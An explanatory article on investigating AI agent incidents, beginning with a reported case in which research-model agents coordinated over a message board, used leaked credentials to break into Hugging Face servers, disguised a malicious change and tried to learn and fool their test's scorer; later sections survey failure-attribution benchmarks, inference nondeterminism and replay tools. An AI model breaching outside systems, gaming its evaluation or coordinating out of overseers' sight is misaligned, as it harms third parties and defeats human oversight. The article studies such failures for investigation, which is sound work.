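The pages the investigators did read were sometimes wrong. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When they asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked.

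A subtler fault was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been *too* harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. In The Indian Express, Wijk calls the AI readers "very credulous". This kind of error is more worrying than a missed file because it biases the results, here towards a kinder picture of the agents' motives. The investigators also suspect that the AI readers made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

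GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have caught it. Using a different company's model might have eased this worry, but that model would presumably have been credulous too.

Spot checks helped less than one might expect. Kirgis and colleagues could check their models' findings by hand because their test had only 50 tasks. In the Hugging Face case, verifying a single claim meant working out what a coded message meant, which could require reading much of the surrounding transcript. Wijk and colleagues say they had to rely substantially on their AI readers' judgment. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But reading all the text would have taken a person about a century, so the alternative to using unreliable AI readers was to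 leave most of it unread.

### What the transcripts established

For all this, the investigators learned a great deal. They could reconstruct the sequence in some detail:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent called PHASEONE10841 starts the main message board |
| 9 July, morning | It passes its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them |
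| 11 July, early morning | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the leading coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

OpenAI's account of the attack broadly agrees with this sequence, with small differences. For example, Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14 that an agent found in a public dataset. Only some of the 14 may have mattered to the agents, or the two counts may cover different things.

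The records also helped the investigators work out the agents' roles. At first, they weren't sure that a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. With a fuller set of records, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they found that each name usually did belong to one agent. The agent that took over the notes on 9 July appears in their report as PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. They estimate that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But other agents took over as coordinators for the attack on Hugging Face.

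The mailboxes show what a transcript can add to a message log. With thousands of entries in one list, agents began to create separate directories where others could leave messages for them. The board shows one such mailbox on the evening of 9 July, another about five hours later, and more after that. Nobody ever wrote to the first mailbox, and the second agent describes the mailbox in its chain of thought as a new convention that it might introduce, so it seems to have had the idea independently. Someone with only the board would probably conclude that the idea had spread from the first agent. A later agent clearly did copy the idea, because it mentions "this new convention" in its reasoning just after looking at someone else's mailbox.

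The agents' stated reasons are perhaps the most valuable part of the record. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Moral objections did sometimes stop an action. An agent that had found a way to send email considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), though neither seems to have had the same objection to using stolen credentials.

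The investigators also found in the chains of thought the misunderstanding behind the incident. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the named vulnerability, so instead of simply submitting the flags, they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already worked out. The investigators could not tell from the transcripts that the agents' belief was false and had to learn this from OpenAI.

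### Two readings of the motive

Published accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. On 29 July, the day the investigators arrived at OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In its August report, OpenAI likewise wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

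They base this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An AI reader tagged each agent's reasoning with every motive that it could find:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
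| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

By these counts, nearly every agent had both of the disputed motives. The difference comes from a later step, when the AI reader picked one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators say the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want a record of another agent's attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. They had no time to check the tags carefully.

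The scorer explanation still looks somewhat better, because many of the agents were already very confident that their task had no solution and so had little use for an answer key. But there is little evidence for choosing between the explanations, even though every one of these agents wrote out its reasoning. Separately, the written reasons may differ from what actually caused the model's behavior.

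### What stayed unknown

Nobody has publicly explained why so many agents stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a time when their budgets would all run out. They did not check the ends of these transcripts to confirm this, and a program that shuts an agent down from outside may leave no trace there. The logs of the system that starts and stops the runs might show the cause. The agents that stopped probably never submitted anything, and nobody knows whether their plans would have worked.

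In a few places, the investigators quote a phrase from the messages and say they don't know what it means, and they mark several of their paraphrases as guesses. They also never found out why some agents thought Hugging Face's servers might be connected to their own test, or whether the agents had good reason to think so.

The largest unknown is what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The investigators searched for attempts to alert a human and found between three and six agents that had considered it, but none that had tried. One of these wrote, "We can notify? No user." It might have reported the breach if it had had a tool for doing so, or the remark might have been an excuse. To find out, someone would have to rerun the model from that point many times with a reporting tool available.

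The investigators could not do this, because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may well have been a sensible safety measure, but it left the investigators with an enormous record of the model's behaviour and no way to test the model itself. In a proposal written shortly before the first visit, METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

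After the incident, OpenAI ran one experiment of roughly this kind, testing how often a model breaks into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. If that result holds up, the agents' setting mattered a great deal, but nobody could have measured its effect from the July transcripts because all of those agents ran without those protections.

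### The weeks before and after

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators saw one transcript from 26 June, but nearly everything else they saw dated from the July week. OpenAI's own report goes back to May and traces some of the causes to that month.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Break-ins to get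 around a blocked task had also become more common, and in some cases training had rewarded them.

This probably explains much of why agents in July looked for one another so readily. None of it appears in the 1,300 transcripts, because an agent's transcript starts when its run starts and an agent does not remember its training. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators' remit did not extend to following that up.

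The outside investigation also did not cover the period after 13 July. On 19 July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Indian Express, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said this break-in was probably more important than the Hugging Face attack for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's report remains the main source for everything outside the one week that the investigation covered in detail.

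OpenAI had also come across the message boards before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert from a monitoring tool traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Although staff had read the relevant record and described it correctly, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the board's significance at the time.

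Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when staff investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

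## Finding the cause of a failure in a complete log

The Hugging Face investigators had far more text than they could read, so it is hard to tell which of their questions stayed open because information was missing and which because they lacked time. Short logs help separate the two. Researchers have collected failed runs that a person can read in about half an hour, and have asked people and models to name the agent and step that caused each failure, a task called failure attribution.

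### 184 failed runs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for the task. The benchmark contains the logs of 184 runs that ended in a wrong answer. For 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an "orchestrator" directs specialists such as a web browser and a file reader. Those logs have up to 130 steps.

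Three experts divided the logs equally. For each log, they named one agent and one step as the cause of the failure, described what had gone wrong, and noted whether they were unsure. Each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's labels. The work took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

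The experts spent some of that time looking outside the log. When an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, they had to visit the sites themselves to see whether the agent had missed it or the sites did not have it.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model, GPT-4o, do the same job. In the first, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the second, it went through the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step that it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step was left. They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the original question. Averaged over both settings and both kinds of system, the results were:

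| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best step-level result is only slightly better than guessing, and a model that read the whole log did worse than guessing. Guessing does fairly well because many of the logs are short. On the Magentic-One logs, guessing finds the right step about 4% of the time, and the best of the three methods found it 8.8% of the time, or in about five logs out of 58. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods scored close to zero. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, got 13.8% of the Magentic-One steps right when it read step by step, but DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of four comparisons.

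The models were more useful for rougher questions. When GPT-4o read a whole Magentic-One log, it came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time. Across all the Magentic-One logs, all three methods identified the agent that was most often at fault. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve first.

### What makes an error decisive

Zhang and colleagues define the right answer formally. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(i,t) be the same run with the mistake that agent i made at step t corrected. That mistake is a *decisive error* if

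Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0,

which means that correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

The log contains the value of Z(τ) but not that of Z(τ^(i,t)), because the corrected run never took place. We have to infer how that run would have gone, which depends on what the agents do after the corrected step. In the definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake as well. Suppose an agent makes a harmless slip at step 2 and a fatal mistake at step 8. Correcting the slip and everything after it makes the run succeed, so the slip counts as the earliest decisive error. Zhang and colleagues can hardly have intended this.

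The alternative is to correct one step and let the agents continue from there. But agents sample their output, so the corrected run might succeed in seven attempts out of ten. Z(τ^(i,t)), the outcome of the corrected run, then has no single value, and we can conclude at most that the correction raises the chance of success.

The experts' written guidelines were looser than the definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the one with the most serious mistake, and if no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. The guidelines allowed for "some subjectivity". The most serious mistake in a run is not always the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, so the labels may not match the definition even where all three experts agreed.

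An invented log shows how easily people can disagree. Suppose that after the Lisbon mistake the travel firm adds a fourth agent, a checker, which has to approve every flight before the payer buys it. The next log looks like this:

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Told the searcher to find a Thursday morning flight to Madrid for under €200, for a meeting at 11:00 |
| 2 | Searcher | Sent the checker a €140 flight that lands at 10:20 |
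| 3 | Checker | Approved it as a morning flight within the budget |
| 4 | Payer | Bought the ticket |

The traveller reaches the meeting half an hour late, and there are two reasonable views about which agent is to blame. The firm's engineer blames the searcher, which chose a flight that landed only 40 minutes before the meeting, though its instructions included the meeting time. The travel manager blames the checker, because its only job is to catch such mistakes and the firm had not yet paid for anything at step 3.

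The two disagree partly about what a checker should do, which the firm has to decide and more logging won't settle. But their dispute also depends on facts that this log doesn't contain. If no earlier flight cost less than €200, the searcher could not have done better at step 2 with the instructions it had. If the checker received only the searcher's message, it had no way to tell when the meeting began.

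### Adding the agents' inputs

Like the Madrid log, the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote, but not the full text each agent had received at the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much this matters. It contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and the paper treats its planning and tool-using modules as separate components. Software between the agents and the model copied every request and response, so each step comes with the agent's instructions, the history it could see, anything the system had added and the raw results of its tools. Each run also comes with a description of the whole system, including its code.

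Chen and colleagues then removed parts of this record and tested a reader, itself an agent that could open individual steps, on what was left:

| What the reader received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The fuller record nearly doubles step accuracy. Removing the inputs lowers accuracy more than removing the description of the system, which fits the Madrid case, where the manager's complaint depends on what the checker had received. Chen and colleagues also concluded that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, or about 39 runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs. The experts who labelled those runs must have guessed or used information from elsewhere.

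Even with the complete log, the reader named the wrong step 70% of the time. In Magentic-One runs, it found 52% of the mistakes made in the last third but only 8% of those made in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake, such as giving a subtask to the wrong agent, often has no visible effect until much later.

They also define the cause of a failure differently from Zhang and colleagues, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake is not yet fatal if a later agent has the job of catching it. Under this definition the cause in the Madrid log is the checker at step 3, whereas under the definition in Who&When it is step 2 or even step 1, where the planner could have given a latest landing time. The same answer about the same log could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

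"Inevitable" is also a strong word for systems that sample their output. There was a tiny chance that the payer would query the landing time and refuse to buy the ticket, so failure was not strictly inevitable until the ticket was bought. The experts who labelled the runs presumably ignored such remote possibilities and judged each agent by what it was supposed to do.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues reran the system as well as reading the log. For each suspected step, they reran the system up to that point, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the supposed mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They stopped after three steps partly because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not rescue the run. Such a run may have no decisive error as Zhang and colleagues define it, although their experts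 still had to name one.

### From a list of steps to a causal graph

A log lists steps in chronological order, but a step often has little to do with the one just before it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CHIEF that has a language model work out which steps depend on which before it looks for the cause of a failure.

The model first divides the run into subtasks. Within each subtask, it sorts what every agent did into observations, thoughts, actions and results. It then links subtasks to one another, agents to one another, and each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. In the Madrid log, it would link the checker's step that used the landing time to the searcher's step that supplied it.

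Next, the model writes a standard for each subtask, which Wang and colleagues call a virtual oracle. Each standard consists of the subtask's goal, its preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. The model compares the run with these standards, working backwards from the last subtask, and narrows the search for the cause from subtasks to agents and then to steps.

A suspect step may only have passed on an earlier mistake, so the model checks the step's inputs. If they were correct, it attributes the failure to that step. If they were already wrong, it follows the links back to the point where the information first became wrong. When the agents got stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner kept giving the same instruction after repeated errors, or to the agent carrying out the work if the planner had tried new approaches and that agent kept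 failing. It excludes any mistake that the agents later corrected.

Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF on Who&When with various parts switched off. These are the step accuracies when the model also had the correct answer to the original question:

| Parts in use | Magentic-One logs | CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole log) | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Graph | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Graph and standards | 22.4% | 34.1% |
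| Graph and tracing of causes | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| All three | 29.3% | 52.0% |

The graph produced about half of the gain on the long logs, and on the short ones the combination of all three parts mattered most. CHIEF's step accuracy on the short logs also varied with the choice of model, from 33% to 52% across six models.

CHIEF's logs were no fuller than those available to earlier methods, so they must have contained useful evidence that those methods missed. But CHIEF also used information from outside the logs. To divide up a run and write the standards, its model looks up worked solutions that people wrote for similar questions from the same two collections that Who&When draws on. One of these explains how to find gyms within five miles of the Mothman Museum in West Virginia. CHIEF excludes the solution to the question at hand, but the other solutions still give the model information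 about how an agent should approach such a question, which the log does not contain.

Other methods have improved on the early results. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports that a small model that scores each step without generating text beats language models at finding the step that caused the failure, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. Its score depends partly on where a step falls in the run, which can raise accuracy without explaining why that step mattered. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how mistakes spread and claims higher step accuracy than CHIEF on both halves of Who&When. It also finds that every method is still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

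In Wang and colleagues' comparison, FAMAS scored highest on the long Magentic-One logs. This older method reruns the failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. It found the right step in 24 of the 58 long logs (41.4%), against 17 for CHIEF, but did much worse than CHIEF on the short ones. Its advantage comes from the new runs, which are not in the original log. The 41.4% figure may be unreliable, because Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other methods and could not match the published results.

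### Weak readers and ambiguous labels

Someone who believes the logs are sufficient has two good replies to the low scores. The first is that the readers were weak. The rise from 13.5% to 52% on the short logs supports this, since nobody had added anything to those logs. Scores will probably keep rising, and the 14% from 2025 does not measure what the logs contain.

The other reply is that the labels are to blame, because a benchmark with one correct answer per log marks sensible alternatives as wrong. The best evidence comes from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by In, Kim and colleagues (2026), who hired three experts to read 289 logs independently and flag every step that had contributed to the failure. Of the flagged steps, only 16.2% were flagged by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and the remaining 56.1% by just one. By these figures, if one expert flagged a step,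 the chance that a given colleague had also flagged it was a little under half.

The experts often disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. In one example, one expert expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. The first will see a mistake at a step that looks fine to the second.

In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the suspect steps, with the steps that most experts had flagged at the top, and the models did far better than chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs, against 0.31 for random guessing. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they were. This is partly right, but the same model scored only 0.44 on the long logs, against 0.13 for guessing, so models may still read long logs poorly. The experts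 could also flag as many steps as they liked, which probably produced more disagreement than asking for a single cause would have.

Chen and colleagues found more agreement among people. Before any discussion, their three experts' labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they also write that they divided the runs evenly among the experts in that round, so it's unclear how many runs more than one person labelled. If the figures are sound, ambiguity alone does not explain why models miss 70% of the steps.

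Both replies are largely correct about the scores, but they don't show that the cause is in the log. A reader with a perfect score on Who&When would agree with three experts about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, but neither the reader nor the experts saw that happen.

### Testing a suspected cause

Like Kirgis and colleagues, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs alone. They cite MAST, an earlier study of 150 runs, in which failures to verify results appeared "frequently even in successful runs". An expert who reads only failed runs might well blame a missing check each time. The same objection applies to how CHIEF traces causes, because a model reasons about the corrected run and nobody executes it.

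Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to freeze a run at the suspected step, change only the suspected cause, and let the agents continue. This is rare so far. They had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures, and neither coder found more than three that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent from there.

Researchers can also start from successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the researchers who built Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, inserted one error into each run and kept the 12,326 that then failed. Because they inserted the errors themselves, their labels are much more likely to identify the cause of a failure than an expert's opinion is, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

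But it does not remove the ambiguity. *DeFA* (2026), a paper on another attribution method, notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. If someone had inserted the 10:20 flight into the searcher's message in the Madrid case, the insertion would have caused the late arrival, but the travel manager could still reasonably blame the checker for approving the flight.

To find the cause of a failure that arose by itself, the investigator has to restore the run as it was, and restoring identical files may not be enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical down to the last byte, but they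 left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, all 24 matched.

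## Running the same agents again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp got their restored runs to match, but they used a fixed script in place of a model. Real agents vary in more ways. If the travel firm ran its agents again on the same request, it might get a different ticket because the software drew different tokens at random, the server rounded numbers differently, or the messages between the agents arrived in a different order.

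### Why a second run can differ

Sampling is the easiest of these to control, because the operator can fix the seed. The same weights, text, settings and arithmetic then always give the same tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The operator can also avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero, which by convention makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token.

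At temperature zero, a model should therefore give the same answer to the same question every time. It often doesn't, because computers store the numbers inside a model with only a few significant digits, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 and one of the 4s, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with the two 4s, it gets 8, and then 1008, which rounds to 1010.

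A model's layers consist largely of long sums, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. Its chips have many cores, and when the batch is large, each core can add up whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. The searcher's scores can therefore differ slightly at 14:02 and 14:05 because other customers sent more requests in between.

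A tiny rounding difference usually changes nothing, because one token is well ahead of the rest. But in an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so rounding can put "butter" ahead. The model then computes every later token from a different text, and the two recipes may have little in common by the end.

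Rounding can also change the output when sampling is on. One common sampling method draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. If the range for "approve" ends at 0.600 in one run and 0.598 in the next, a draw of 0.599 picks "approve" the first time and a different token the second, even with the same seed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts in four fairly small models. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, so a model is most sensitive to rounding when no token is close to certain.

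The order in which agents receive messages can change between runs, even with a seed and careful arithmetic. Suppose the firm runs two searchers at once, and the payer buys the first flight it receives that costs less than €200. If one airline's website is slow the next day, the other searcher's message arrives first, and the firm buys a different ticket even if both searchers write exactly what they wrote the day before. To replay the purchase, the firm needs the order in which the payer received the messages, which may differ from the order in which the searchers sent them.

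Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentReplay*, built a recorder that stores some of this information. It logs which requests had to wait for which others and how long each tool took. It gets the dependencies from the program that runs the agents, because inferring them from the times could give the wrong order. The replay forces the model to output the recorded tokens so that different servers can be compared for speed on identical work. It therefore can't show whether the agents would have chosen the same tokens again.

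### The price of identical answers

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that answers at temperature zero vary mainly because the server's batch size changes, not because cores finish in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got results identical to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests also gives the same answers. But a customer controls only their own request, and the other requests change the size of the batch.

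The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City". Most of the variety must have come from differences later in the text, since those 992 answers were still identical at that point.

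Next, the lab replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new routines. Improving one of them cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than usual. The lab had not put much effort into making the routines faster.

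A single different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call, so small differences can grow into very different runs. Pan and colleagues ran an agent 50 times at temperature zero on each of two tasks involving Python software libraries. On the SymPy task, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive cycles of tool calls and text, and the longest run produced nearly eight times the average amount of output. None of the runs on the other task got stuck. An engineer with only one log of the SymPy task might conclude that the agent could never do it, or that it had no particular trouble with it, depending on the log.

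Repeatable serving has since become a standard option in open-source software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the lab's approach, and its rival vLLM did the same. In *LLM-42* (January 2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed between 24% and 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. With 11 requests in normal mode, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415.

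A newer method, LLM-42, slows the server less. The server generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them to the customer. If one differs, the server discards everything after the last match and continues from the recomputed token. Mismatches are rare enough that in the case with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second, close to full speed. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to redo at most 11% of the tokens. Gond and colleagues tested only a small model with 8 billion weights, so the slowdown may differ for the largest models. They also thought that the older approach's large slowdown might explain why operators mostly kept repeatable mode for debugging and verification.

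A company that runs its own models can get identical answers if it accepts some extra cost and engineering work. A firm that rents a model cannot do this for itself. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a seed usually cannot remove the numerical variation in a service that someone else manages. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offers customers a seed setting but promises only "mostly consistent" results. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the provider can also change or withdraw the model. Providers could solve much of this by selling repeatable answers as an option and keeping old versions available, so the obstacle for outsiders is partly commercial.

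Live environments are harder to reproduce. An investigator who reruns the searcher can give it the stored copy of the fare page instead of today's page. But recordings cover only the requests that the agents made. If the searcher opens a different airline's page this time, the investigator has to fetch the current page, which may have changed, or make one up. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that the company has since replaced, so a rerun would need a convincing copy of the servers as they stood in July, including the parts that no agent had visited.

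### What an exact replay leaves out

Suppose the firm solves all these problems and can replay the Lisbon booking exactly. The searcher picks the same flight every time, which confirms that the record is accurate. But the firm still can't tell whether the searcher had a 99% or a 5% chance of picking that flight, because an exact replay repeats the same random draws.

Somebody with the weights can get part of the answer by reading off the probability of each recorded token. However, the searcher could have worded the same choice in many ways, and the probability of the choice is the sum over all of them. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations, so nobody can add up the relevant ones. The practical method is to resample by going back to the step, letting the model choose again repeatedly with fresh random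 draws, and counting the results.

Joshi and colleagues think it is a mistake to try to make answers identical. They argue that a model is a set of probabilities, and that tests with a single fixed answer miss rare but dangerous outputs. They want the frequencies of different answers to stay the same across runs and machines, even if individual answers vary. They are right about the limits of a single answer, but determinism doesn't prevent sampling. An investigator can run a repeatable server with a thousand different seeds and then repeat any of those runs to examine it more closely.

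### A failure that needs two agents

The Madrid booking shows what resampling can add. The searcher chose a flight that landed too late, and the checker approved it. Suppose that with the same request and fares, the searcher makes that mistake in 20% of runs, and the checker approves such a flight in 50% of the runs where it sees one. Suppose also that the planner and the payer always do the same thing. The traveller arrives late only if both mistakes happen, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

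The single log contains a bad choice and a bad approval. It doesn't show that the same agents would have got the traveller there on time in nine runs out of ten. A firm with only this log might replace the whole system or dismiss the failure as a fluke, and either would be a guess.

Now suppose that the firm reruns the booking many times. It holds some choices as they were in the log and lets the agents make the others again:

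| Choices held as in the log | Chance that the traveller arrives late |
|---|---|
| Both agents' choices | 100% |
| Only the searcher's choice | 50% |
| Only the checker's choice | 20% |
| Neither | 10% |

If the searcher chooses again while the checker's approval stands, the chance of failure falls by 80 percentage points, from 100% to 20%. If the checker decides again while the searcher's flight stands, it falls by 50 points. These drops add up to 130 points, but letting both agents choose again lowers the chance of failure by only 90. The sum is too high because in some reruns either change alone would have saved the traveller, and it counts those reruns once for each agent.

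The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total fairly among several contributors. Start with neither choice held, so that the chance of failure is 10%. Then hold the choices one at a time, note how much each adds, and average over the possible orders:

- Searcher first: holding its choice raises the chance from 10% to 50% (40 points), and holding the checker's choice then raises it to 100% (50 points).
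- Checker first: holding its choice raises the chance from 10% to 20% (10 points), and holding the searcher's choice then raises it to 100% (80 points).

The searcher's share is (40 + 80) / 2 = 60 points, and the checker's is (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 points. The shares add up to 90 points, the total for the two agents working together.

The checker gets the smaller share, although it is the less reliable agent, because the searcher's mistake was more unusual and so accounts for more of the difference between this run and a typical one. That is a reasonable explanation of one failure, but the firm can't use it to decide which agent to improve. Halving either agent's error rate would reduce late arrivals from 10% to 5%, so the firm should probably start with whichever is cheaper to fix.

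The firm would have to estimate all these percentages from a limited number of reruns. If 10 out of 100 reruns fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 17%. Logs can also show frequencies if there are enough of them and the cases are alike, so a firm that books many similar trips might not need reruns. In the logs of 100 such bookings, it would find about 20 late flights from the searcher, about 10 of which the checker had let through. The Hugging Face attack happened once, so there is no comparable series of logs to count.

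### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool, published in June 2026, for this kind of analysis. The tool restores an agent's run at a chosen step and lets the agent continue from there many times. In the basic operation, the same model chooses again with nothing else changed, which measures how much the outcome depended on the choice at that step. The user can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model.

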